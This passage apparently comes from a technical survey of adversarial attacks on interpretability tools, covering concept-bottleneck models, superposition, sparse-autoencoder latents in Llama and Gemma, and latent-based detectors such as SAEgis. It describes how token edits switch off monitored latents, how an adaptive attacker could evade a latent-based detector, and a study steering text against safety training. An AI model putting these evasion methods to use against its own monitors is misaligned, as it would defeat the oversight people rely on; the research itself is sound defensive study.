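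In the stop sign case, attack A exposes a real mistake whatever the concept classifiers do, because the network's own answer is wrong. A violation of the reverse rule, "not octagonal implies not stop sign", is harder to interpret. If the network still answers "stop sign" correctly and only the octagon score has changed, ordinary attacks can't find the failure, but the fault may lie entirely in the attached classifier.

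The concept classifiers for traffic signs had average F1 scores of at least 0.98 for colours and for shapes. For symbols, such as the word "STOP" or the number on a speed limit sign, the averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.65 across the five networks, yet most of the rules depend on a symbol. Retraining made the classifiers less accurate, because the researchers kept them fixed while the network's activations changed. VGG-16's average for symbols fell from 0.65 to about 0.01 after either kind of retraining, so its concept scores after retraining are very weak evidence of which symbols it detects.

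Some of the rules are wrong. Under one rule, a sign is "no entry" exactly when it is circular and white with a red border, but speed limit signs also fit that description. A network that classifies a speed limit sign correctly, with correct concept scores, therefore breaks this rule without any attack. The digit rules contradict each other, because an eight must have a crossing, but anything with a crossing must be a four or a seven.

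Other researchers have changed concept readings without altering the network. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed how important a concept appeared to be for a class by perturbing the example pictures that define the concept. Even random noise in the examples had an effect. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a concept's direction also depends strongly on the pictures chosen to represent its absence. This choice is fairly arbitrary, and an attacker can exploit it.

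One useful check would be to train several concept classifiers on different examples and see whether the same picture breaks the rule with all of them. Another would be to remove the octagon direction from the activation and see whether the stop sign score falls. If it doesn't, the network may not use that direction to recognise stop signs, even if the concept classifier reads it accurately. (Attacks on sparse autoencoder latents raise the same question about the dictionary.)

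### Models that answer through their concepts

The first part of a concept bottleneck model turns a picture into scores for named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and the second part predicts a class from those scores alone. The concept scores come from the model itself rather than a separate concept classifier, so a wrong score is an error in the model.

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, searched for small pixel changes that alter the predicted concepts but not the predicted class. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, their attack erased 66% of the targeted concepts when the model's two parts had been trained together, compared with 1% for an ordinary attack that ignores the concepts. In a medical example, the attack raises the bone spur score for a knee X-ray without changing the overall grade of disease,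 which could lead a doctor to recommend unnecessary treatment. Adversarial training against changes to the concepts and a different training schedule together cut the erasure rate on birds to 23%.

These attacks make the model's explanation wrong. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, instead changes the concept scores in order to change the class. He calculates the change directly on the scores, without searching for a picture that would produce it. If the second part is linear, the smallest change that lifts target class $t$ above the true class $y$ is

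$$\delta=\frac{\beta+\epsilon}{\|w_t-w_y\|^2}\,(w_t-w_y)$$

where $\beta$ is the true class's lead over the target, $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the weights of the two classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. With a lead of 2 and weight vectors that lie 4 apart, the concept scores have to move by about 0.5. A fuller version of the attack also takes the other classes into account.

Sridhar tested a model with 312 concepts on 15 of CUB's 200 species. His defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that gets smaller when an attack needs a larger change.

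| Strength of defence | Accuracy | Reported average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The paper's abstract combines results from two of these settings. It reports that the necessary change rises to over 4,200 and that accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline, but accuracy falls by more than 10 percentage points when the necessary change exceeds 4,200.

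The largest values can't be the lengths of the shortest changes that switch a picture's class. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so no valid change to 312 of them can be longer than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7. If one picture needed a longer change than that, every possible set of concept scores would produce the same class, and the model would give one answer for all 15 species, which is inconsistent with its 61.6% accuracy. The values may be too large because the fuller version of the attack solves for a near-tie among all the classes, which can require a much longer change than making one class overtake the others.

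The value of 14.30 is possible, but it still concerns concept scores, not pictures. Sridhar proves a lower limit on the pixel change needed, but the limit depends on how sharply the first part of the model responds to pixels, which he doesn't measure. He shows two photographs in which pixel changes fooled the undefended model but not the defended one. He also mentions that 73% of attacks transferred between architectures, but doesn't describe the experiment.

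Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers built on the same network. They attacked pictures of birds through an image generator, either by changing its latent or by switching named attributes on and off inside it. The bottleneck model resisted the latent changes better than the ordinary classifier did, but it resisted the attribute changes less well. They think this helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks make models more robust. Under random changes, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength tested, but only one of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

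Switching five of a bird's attributes may turn it into a different species, in which case a classifier should change its answer. Zhang and Hu's team treat every changed answer as a sign of instability, so they may be counting some correct answers as mistakes.

### Keeping the object and changing the rest

*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" to mean the identity of one object, such as a particular corgi. (This is a different Zhang.) The attack makes a new picture of the same corgi, in any pose, viewpoint or background, and the classifier labels it as a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

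They describe an attack as drawing a picture at random from a distribution:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\propto p_{\text{vic}}(x)\,p_{\text{dis}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x)\propto e^{-c\,f(x)}$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ gives higher probability to pictures for which the classifier's loss $f$ on the target class is low, and $c$ sets how much this matters. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ gives higher probability to pictures close to the original. If $p_{\text{dis}}(x)\propto e^{-D(x)}$, where $D$ is the distance from the original picture, the most probable result is the picture that minimises $D(x)+c\,f(x)$. Szegedy's team used the same kind of trade-off to make a classifier label photographs as ostriches.

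Zhang and McDonagh's team replaced the distribution around one picture with a diffusion model fine-tuned on 30 varied, generated pictures of the object. A wider distribution should overlap more with the victim distribution, leaving more pictures that both show the corgi and fool the classifier. They tested 26 objects with 30 target classes each, drew ten pictures per attack and kept one. If the classifier ranked the target class equally high for several pictures, the conservative version kept the one with the lowest target probability and the aggressive version kept the one with the highest. The table compares both versions with the single-picture version and with DiffAttack, which alters one picture through a diffusion model's generator latent. Transfer is the average over five other networks that had no adversarial training.

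| Attack | Success on ResNet50 | Transfer | Judged to show the same object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture | 59.2% | 0.4% | 80% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 1.3% | 76% |
| Whole object, conservative | 97.8% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Whole object, aggressive | 97.8% | 1.7% | 88% |

The wider distribution made the attack much stronger on the network it was built for, but almost none of the pictures made another network predict the target class. Variety helped transfer somewhat on a looser measure. When the team drew one picture per attack, the target was among ResNet152's 100 most likely classes for 22% of the single-picture attacks and 44% of the whole-object attacks.

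The team's explanation is that two classifiers' victim distributions overlap mainly on pictures that clearly show the target class. Attacks that transfer well often add visible parts of the target, as the diffusion attack by Collins and colleagues does. An attack that must preserve the corgi's identity can't add much of the target.

The low transfer also makes it doubtful that pose or background fools the classifier, because an unusual pose that confused ResNet50 would probably confuse a similar network at least some of the time. The pictures could instead contain fine patterns that work only on ResNet50. Comparing a picture with the original doesn't show which change mattered, since everything except the object may change at once.

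## Attacks predicted from overlapping features in small models

Nobody has a full list of the features that a network like ResNet50 represents, so researchers can't predict which of them an attack should change. In a small enough network, they can choose the features themselves, read each feature's direction from the weights, and use the angles between the directions to work out which attack needs the smallest perturbation.

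### Five features in a plane

Take the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five feature directions $v_1$ to $v_5$ of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. The input is a list of five feature strengths, $x_1$ to $x_5$. The network stores them as $h=x_1v_1+\dots+x_5v_5$ and reads feature $i$ back as $v_i\cdot h$. (Elhage's network also had a ReLU and a bias, which this example leaves out.)

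When only feature 1 is active, $x_1=1$ and $h=v_1$. The readout is 1 for feature 1, $\cos 72°=0.31$ for features 2 and 5 even though they are absent, and $\cos 144°=-0.81$ for features 3 and 4. The attacker has to close the gap of 0.69 between the readouts for features 1 and 2.

If the attacker changes the strengths by $\delta$, feature 2 gains $g\cdot\delta$ on feature 1, where

$$g_i=v_i\cdot(v_2-v_1)$$

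Among changes $\delta$ of a given length, the one parallel to $g$ gains the most, $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$. The shortest change that closes the gap therefore has length $0.69/\|g\|$. The first column of the table gives $g$, whose length is $\sqrt{0.69^2+0.69^2+1.12^2+1.12^2}=1.86$, so the shortest change has length $0.69/1.86=0.37$.

| Feature | $g$ in the pentagon | Cheapest change | Cheapest change, no negative strengths | Cheapest change, five orthogonal features |
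|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of change | | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Features 3 and 5 account for 72% of the squared length of the smallest change. Feature 3 is 72 degrees from feature 2 and 144 degrees from feature 1, so each unit of it adds 0.31 to the reading of feature 2 and subtracts 0.81 from the reading of feature 1. Lowering feature 5 has a similar effect. Raising feature 2 itself is less efficient because it also raises the reading of feature 1.

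With five orthogonal features, each reading equals that feature's strength. The gap is 1, $g$ is $(-1,1,0,0,0)$ with length $\sqrt2$, and the attack needs a perturbation of length $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. It changes only features 1 and 2, and both end up with a strength of 0.5, so their equal readings are correct. In the pentagon, feature 1 still has a strength of 0.86 after the attack and feature 2 has only 0.14, but the network incorrectly gives both a reading of 0.65.

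Many features can be present or absent but not negative. Under this constraint, the attacker cannot lower feature 5, which starts at zero. Without its entry, $g$ has length 1.48 and the required perturbation grows to $0.69/1.48=0.47$, still a third smaller than in the orthogonal case. Feature 3 alone now accounts for most of the attack's effect.

### A trained classifier

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this calculation on small networks that had learned their own arrangements of directions. The input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which is evidence for one of $k$ classes. The right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers with a matrix $W_e$, then computes the class scores from them with a second matrix, whose row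 for class $c$ is $w_c$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions have to overlap. The predicted attack from class $s$ to class $t$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

which is the pentagon's $g$ in matrix form. (It compares only two classes. In the pentagon, an attack from feature 1 to feature 3 would make feature 2 read highest first.)

The researchers can recompute the right answer after any change to the input. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the right answer doesn't.

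PGD attacks on the networks produced changes similar to the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of 0 to the predicted ones. Adding a ReLU and a bias made no difference in the two larger cases.

This match is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted attack is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and PGD follows a gradient. A better test is to remove the overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues set $m$ equal to $k$, the network learned orthogonal directions and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They also trained networks in which one class had to stay orthogonal to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

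The same account suggests why attacks transfer, meaning that an attack made on one network also works on another. An attack depends on the angles between directions, so it should work on any network that has learned similar angles, even if the whole arrangement is rotated. To vary how similar the angles were, the team changed which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. They then tested attacks made on one network against others trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the networks learned unrelated arrangements and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

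So attacks can transfer between two networks because both have learned the same overlaps between features from the same data. These were ordinary gradient attacks, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether a person can describe them, so it gives no reason to expect a describable attack to transfer better.

### The replication

Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* is a set of 80 trained image classifiers from an independent replication. The replication also covered the toy networks and confirmed all three main results: the match with the predicted attack, the effect of overlap, and the link between similar arrangements and transfer.

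The match was even closer, with a cosine similarity of 1.00 in all three cases, probably because the replicators let PGD keep running after the answer changed. They found the same match in networks without superposition, where the attacks pointed in the predicted direction but still failed. This supports the view that the match mostly reflects how gradients behave.

The next table gives the share of inputs that the toy networks still classified correctly under attack.

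| Classes per dimension | Original, $m=2$ | Replication, $m=2$ | Original, $m=5$ | Replication, $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Both teams found that crowding makes these networks easier to attack, since accuracy decreases down every column. The replicators attribute their higher figures for $m=2$ to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. Most of their figures for $m=5$ are lower. Their attack was stronger there because it used random starting points and larger steps that the original paper describes but its released code omits.

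Stevinson's team also concluded that wider networks are more robust at the same level of crowding. But the narrower network was more robust in the first row of their own results. In the replication, it was more robust in two rows and equally robust in a third.

The replicators disagree in part with the original account of how the data shapes the arrangement of features. In that account, training pushes features that often occur together towards right angles with each other, because overlap between them would do the most harm. The replicators saw this in networks with enough capacity, but in networks with less, such features collapsed onto a shared direction. Networks trained on similar data still ended up with similar arrangements, so the explanation of why attacks transfer between them still holds.

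### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a layer of width $m$ just before the class scores. The directions they studied were those of the classes, such as "truck" and "horse". For each successful attack, they calculated how far the pixel change pushed each class's score and compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and $w_t-w_s$. They left out the source and target classes, which would have inflated the correlation. The table gives results for a vision transformer trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255.

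| Width of layer | Correlation | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In a very narrow layer, the overlaps predict which other classes an attack will affect. The narrowest transformer is a poor classifier, but a ResNet-50 with 94.5% accuracy also had a correlation of 0.80 at width 2. In a transformer without a built-in narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the model use fewer dimensions.

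Some of this correlation is hard to avoid. If all ten scores come from two numbers, changes in the source and target classes' scores largely determine the changes in the other eight.

The last column is the bigger problem. Removing the overlap stopped the attacks in the toy networks, but here widening the layer to ten removed most of the overlap between classes and left the networks almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that narrow layers don't cause vulnerability just by reducing capacity, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Still, the figures suggest that overlap between class directions isn't the main weakness of these classifiers. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

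Transformers trained from different random starting points on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps, apparently because they found the same pairs of classes hard to tell apart. Transformers that started from a model already trained on ImageNet reached nearly 100% accuracy, and their class directions were evenly spaced in an order that varied at random from run to run. Stronger classifiers may therefore share less of the pattern that let attacks transfer between toy models, at least in the last layer.

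Second Look Research released its image classifiers so that others could measure the overlaps without retraining the models. The classifiers are about as accurate on clean images as the originals.

### Does more superposition mean more vulnerability?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. A network represents more of the features when they are sparser, so Gorton and Lewis used sparsity to control superposition.

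They first repeated an attack from the 2022 work by Elhage's team, which directly calculates the worst change for each output. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability to a gradient attack on the total error also rose overall, but it depended on the features' arrangement as well as their number. It fell sharply at one point, where the features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, which presumably leaves an attacker little to exploit.

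Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the correlation alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network harder to attack. Their next experiment avoids the problem by varying robustness directly, retraining the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs at the same sparsity levels. The retrained networks were more robust and represented fewer features. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had twice as much interference on average as the robust one. Many of the retrained networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

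Gorton and Lewis calculate features per dimension from the size of the weights. This makes sense in a network that uses the same weights to compress and rebuild its input, but in many ordinary classifiers one could rescale the weights without changing any answers. For real image models, they therefore trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training leaves activations that vary along fewer directions, which would be easier to rebuild however much the features overlap.

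In the last layer, a clean picture activated 126 autoencoder latents on average, and a picture attacked with PGD activated 351. A single-step attack barely changed the count (128). The increase under PGD fits the idea that attacks use many overlapping features, but it could also occur because an autoencoder trained on normal activations responds erratically to unusual ones.

No one could directly raise or lower superposition in the real networks, so the experiments on them show at most that robustness affects superposition. The evidence that superposition affects robustness comes only from toy models.

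In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. They estimated how many features a network effectively uses from how evenly activity is spread across an autoencoder's latents. Adversarial training sometimes raised this number while making the network more robust. They report that the number tends to rise when the task is simple and the network has capacity to spare, and to fall when the task is demanding or capacity is short. Gorton and Lewis's experiments, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a small network on ImageNet, plausibly fall under the demanding or short-capacity conditions, so the two sets of results can both be right. But if a network can gain features and robustness together, the amount of superposition alone can't determine how vulnerable it is.

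### Correct descriptions that make no sense

In one attack by Stevinson and colleagues, a change to the pixels makes an image classifier label a picture of a truck as a car. The change also raises the score for "ship" and lowers the score for "horse", as the overlaps predict. Saying that the picture became more like a ship and less like a horse would describe these score changes accurately, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier answered "car".

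A feature's role in an attack depends on the angles between its direction and those of the other features, not on its meaning. Suppose that in two networks, feature 1 points along $(1,0)$, feature 2 points along $(0,1)$, and feature 3 represents "horse". The attacker wants to turn feature 1 into feature 2. In the first network, feature 3 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so $v_3\cdot(v_2-v_1)=0$ and changing it achieves nothing. In the second, it points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so the product is $-1.41$ and lowering feature 3 is more efficient than changing either of the other two.

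Earlier work found odd cases, such as a printed owl that made a network label a pair of jeans a turtle. If the network's owl and turtle directions overlap, the strangeness of that description isn't good evidence against it. A description that sounds sensible can also mislead, since it may leave out the features that contributed most to the error.

In the toy networks, the attacker changes the features themselves, so the attack works through features 3 and 5. In an image classifier, the "ship" score might rise only as a side effect of moving the truck image towards "car". Removing the part of the pixel change that raises "ship" and checking whether the attack still works would help to show whether the attack depends on "ship".

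An attack that exploits overlapping features can still be easy for people to see and describe. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley trained a small network on handwritten digits and compressed its features into two dimensions. The directions for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0, so Wilkinson and Anley predicted that the network would read a mixture of 3 and 0 as a 5. They drew one by hand in pure black and white, and the network labelled it a 5. A branch of the same network that skipped the compression favoured 3, which suggests that the overlap between directions, rather than any resemblance to a 5, caused the mistake.

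Two dimensions are an extreme case, and overlaps should be smaller in a large model. Wilkinson and Anley measured them in a sparse autoencoder with 65,000 latents for Google's language model Gemma 2. On average, a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with its closest neighbour and 0.25 with its 27th closest. They calculate that any four of those 27 neighbours, fully active together, could add at least as much to the latent's reading as its own feature would, since $4\times0.25=1$.

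Many close neighbours are probably related in meaning, as "legal text" might be to "court", and activating a feature through related features would not be very surprising. Wilkinson and Anley acknowledge that they haven't separated these cases from accidental overlaps. Their calculation also compares decoder directions with one another, but the encoder determines when a latent activates. Testing whether an attacker can activate a chosen latent therefore requires actual inputs.

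## Changing the input to switch sparse autoencoder latents

Li and colleagues searched for inputs that switch latents on or off in the SAEs of several open language models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs for these two had about 131,000 latents each.

The texts were short, such as news headlines and generated sentences about art and science. The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" after each one and ran the SAE on the model's activation at the end of that phrase, where the model is about to name the topic.

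### Eight kinds of attack

Li and colleagues varied their attacks in three ways. The attacker can try to switch one latent or to change the whole set of active latents. The attack can aim to move away from the original latents in any direction (untargeted) or to imitate the latents of a second, unrelated text (targeted). And the attacker can either replace a token or add a short suffix.

For the whole set, they measure success by overlap:

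$$\text{overlap}(z,z')=\frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active latents. If 50 latents are active on the original text and 10 of them are still in the top 50 after the edit, the overlap is 20%. An untargeted attack looks for the edited text $x'$ that has the least overlap with the original $x$. A targeted attack looks for the $x'$ that has the most overlap with the unrelated text $x_2$. In both attacks, $x'$ may differ from $x$ by only a few tokens.

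Overlap changes in jumps, as latents enter or leave the top $k$, so it has no useful gradient. The search therefore uses a smooth substitute, the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs before the SAE sets the small ones to zero. It uses this similarity to shortlist tokens, then keeps the one with the best overlap. For a single latent, the search tries to raise or lower the latent's rank until it switches on or off.

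The next table gives results on the art and science sentences from the first version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The percentages are relative changes, so a rise in overlap from 30% to 45% counts as a 50% increase.

| Attack on the whole set | Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, suffix: fall in overlap with original | 89.1% | 85.5% |
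| Untargeted, replacement: fall in overlap with original | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Targeted, suffix: rise in overlap with unrelated text | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Targeted, replacement: rise in overlap with unrelated text | 29.2% | 31.9% |

The suffix seems much better than the replacement for targeted attacks, but the comparison favors the suffix because the targeted suffix was three tokens long, while the other attacks changed or added one. The replacement figures are also averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better.

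Suffix attacks worked at every depth the researchers tried:

| Model and layer | Overlap with unrelated text, before | After targeted attack | Overlap with original after untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 10 | 41.7% | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, 20 | 32.4% | 56.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 | 21.4% | 51.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 10 | 47.2% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 36.1% | 57.9% | 17.0% |
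| Gemma-2-9B, 30 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 40 | 15.7% | 39.1% | 6.3% |

In deeper layers, it is easier to destroy the original set of latents and harder to reach a high overlap with a chosen set. Overlap is a loose measure. As the "before" column shows, two unrelated sentences share up to 47% of their active latents before any attack, probably in part because both end with the same added words.

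Li and colleagues also attacked single latents. In the published version, they could switch over 60% of the latents they selected, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a latent off. They consistently failed only when trying to turn on the latents with the lowest activation, many of which they think are dead.

### Did the model change, or only the reading of it?

An SAE is a fixed function of the model's activation, so its latents can't change unless the activation does. That change in activation may or may not affect the model's later computation. If the model now represents a different topic, the change in latents reflects a real change in the model rather than an error in the SAE.

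In the first version of their study, Li and colleagues tested whether the attacks also changed the models' outputs. They had the model complete the phrase "The previous sentence is about" with and without the attack, then asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two answers had the same main topic. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own on 98 of 100 pairs. They concluded that the attacks did not notably affect the outputs.

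For the published version, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to detect one broad property of a text, such as whether a headline was about business or whether a review was positive. These classifiers missed the property slightly more often after the attacks. The miss rate rose by at most 2.3 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, 1.5 for Gemma-2-9B, and 4.5 for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the largest increase was for sentiment.

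For the untargeted attacks on the whole set, this evidence favours a fault in the SAE, because the attacks removed most of the original latents but the models usually still represented the topic. However, the test is coarse, since a model could lose much of the detail about a painting and still represent the text as being about art.

Targeted attacks are harder to interpret, as two of the study's examples show. In one, the researchers added a few words about radiation and regulation to a sentence about a painter, and Llama-3-8B still described the artist. In the other, they added "differential geometry" to a sentence about a civil rights statue, and Gemma-2-9B then described the text as about differential geometry. In this second example, the model's representation had changed, so new latents for mathematics would have been correct.

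The same problem affects attempts to turn on a single latent. The search can add a word that names the latent's concept, and the latent ought to activate when that word is present. Checking the main topic doesn't help, because a model can represent an added word without representing it as the topic of the whole text. Li and colleagues assume that the number of edited tokens is a fair guide to how much the meaning has changed. This is often reasonable, but adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

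Turning a latent off is better evidence against the SAE, since most of the original words remain. The researchers' case study used two latents from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents. One responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell", and the other to words such as "was", "has" and "is". In a sentence about a man who is stabbed several times and hurls a radio, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" turned off the first latent at the word "hurled". The man still hurls the radio, so a latent for that kind of verb should have stayed on.

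The first latent may not be a latent for that kind of verb, though. In the original sentence it was also active at "radio" and "post", and the second latent was active at "lipids" and "blood". The lists of typical words clearly leave something out, and the edit may have removed it. These examples are also selected successes, so they don't show how often such attacks work on well-labelled latents.

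To test ordinary rewording, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Although a synonym should barely change the meaning, latent overlap with the original fell to 66% for Llama-3-8B and 69% for Gemma-2-9B. None of the synonyms switched any of the individual latents selected for the study. Many of the weaker latents therefore seem to depend on exact wording, while the strongest ones withstand normal variation and switch only under a deliberate search.

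When the researchers ran the texts altered for one model through the other, untargeted replacements still reduced overlap by 41% to 44%, about half the original effect. Since a harmless synonym reduces overlap by about a third, much of this reduction could be what any out-of-place word would cause. A control with random tokens would show how much.

The attack is better evidence about the SAE than about the language model. It gives anyone who monitors a model through its latents good reason not to treat an inactive latent as proof that a concept is absent. Li and colleagues suggest using such attacks to filter out fragile latents, and expect that more computing power would make the attacks stronger. The attack targets a named feature, but the edit itself is a word like "Mesozoic", which explains the failure no better than a pattern of pixel noise would.

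*Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) describes using sparse latents to guide the writing of adversarial text against safety training.

### Detecting pixel attacks from latents

With images, researchers have mostly used latents to study attacks made by ordinary means. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for faint pixel changes that make a vision-language model describe something the picture doesn't show.

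The SAEgis team trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, using an ordinary image dataset. They then compared 800 clean pictures with 100 attacked ones. The model splits each picture into image tokens. If $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$, and the latent is active on $n_i$ tokens, its score for the picture is

$$\Big(\max_t a_{i,t}\Big)\cdot\log(1+n_i)$$

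A latent therefore scores highly if it is strong somewhere and active in many places. The team kept the 256 latents whose average score rose most under attack. For a new picture, SAEgis calculates the average number of these latents active per token and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold that only 2% of held-out clean pictures exceed. The full version averages the counts from the first block of the vision encoder, a later block, and the layer that passes the picture to the language model.

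The next table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over three image datasets, one of them medical. The "dense" detector checks whether an image's raw activation is closer to the average for clean images or the average for attacked ones, without using an SAE. PIP is an older detector based on the model's attention when someone asks it an irrelevant question. The last column shows how each detector, built using the SSA-CWA attack, scores on two newer and stronger attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack.

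| Detector | Same pictures, same attack | New kind of picture | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three places | 97 | 94 | 97 |
| Dense, three places | 98 | 82 | 98 |
| SAEgis, last place only | 94 | 88 | 56 |
| Dense, last place only | 93 | 75 | 51 |
| PIP | 95 | 79 | 89 |

The sparse latents helped when the type of image changed, for example from holiday-style photographs to medical scans. On attacks the detector hadn't seen, the dense version did just as well, and what mattered was the layer. SAEgis scored 94 on these attacks with latents from the first vision block alone.

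The "new" attacks are also new only in a limited sense, because all three attacks make faint changes to the pixels. None of the tests used a patch or a pasted object. SAEgis can also raise too many false alarms. After the team set it up on medical pictures with FOA-Attack, it flagged about 22 of 100 clean natural pictures, instead of the intended 2.

The 256 latents overlap a good deal between the three collections of pictures. They also overlap between attacks, especially in the first vision block. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which have similar designs, share almost all of them at every depth, but SSA-CWA shares fewer with the other two in later layers. The team attributes this to the attacks having similar fine textures, which the early layers pick up, but different effects on the picture's overall content.

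If the team's explanation is right, the early latents shared across attacks mainly reflect how similar the attacks look, which doesn't establish a shared weakness in the model. A latent that responds to fine-grained noise would be active on all the attacks even if it played no part in the wrong answer. Showing that these latents cause the model's errors would require suppressing them and checking whether its answers recover. It would also be useful to test whether harmless noise of the same strength activates them.

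The team did find that attacked pictures are not too strange for the dictionary. The SAE rebuilt their activations about as accurately as those of clean pictures. That is some evidence against one explanation for the extra latents that PGD switched on in Gorton and Lewis's image classifier, namely that an SAE responds erratically to activations it can't represent. (The models and attacks are different, so it isn't strong evidence.)

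SAEgis was tested only against attackers who didn't know about it. Someone with access to the SAE could add a term to the attack's objective that keeps the 256 latents from activating strongly. Li and colleagues easily turned off latents in language models, which suggests that this might work, particularly because pixels, unlike tokens, can be changed smoothly.

Pictures without added noise can also activate unusual latents. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) examined photographs with misleading labels, unedited photographs that classifiers get wrong, and generated pictures of animals in odd situations. These activated more latents that are rarely active and respond to only a few classes than standard ImageNet pictures did. Jia and colleagues think the pictures distract the model from its usual, more reliable features. However, the misleading sets contain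 10 to 200 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, so a latent would respond to fewer classes in those sets whatever the pictures looked like.

### Suppressing a latent in a robot controller

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of suppressing an attack-related latent in two models that control a simulated robot arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA. Each model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The attack is a patch in the camera's view, optimised to push the movements away from the correct ones. They used one patch per model for all ten tasks.

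They trained an SAE on activations from runs without a patch. Next they made the patch appear and disappear during ten further runs, and looked for the latent whose activation followed it most consistently. A separate linear classifier, trained on both kinds of run, detects the patch from the model's activations. When it does, the defence changes the activation to

$$h'=h-\lambda z_i d_i$$

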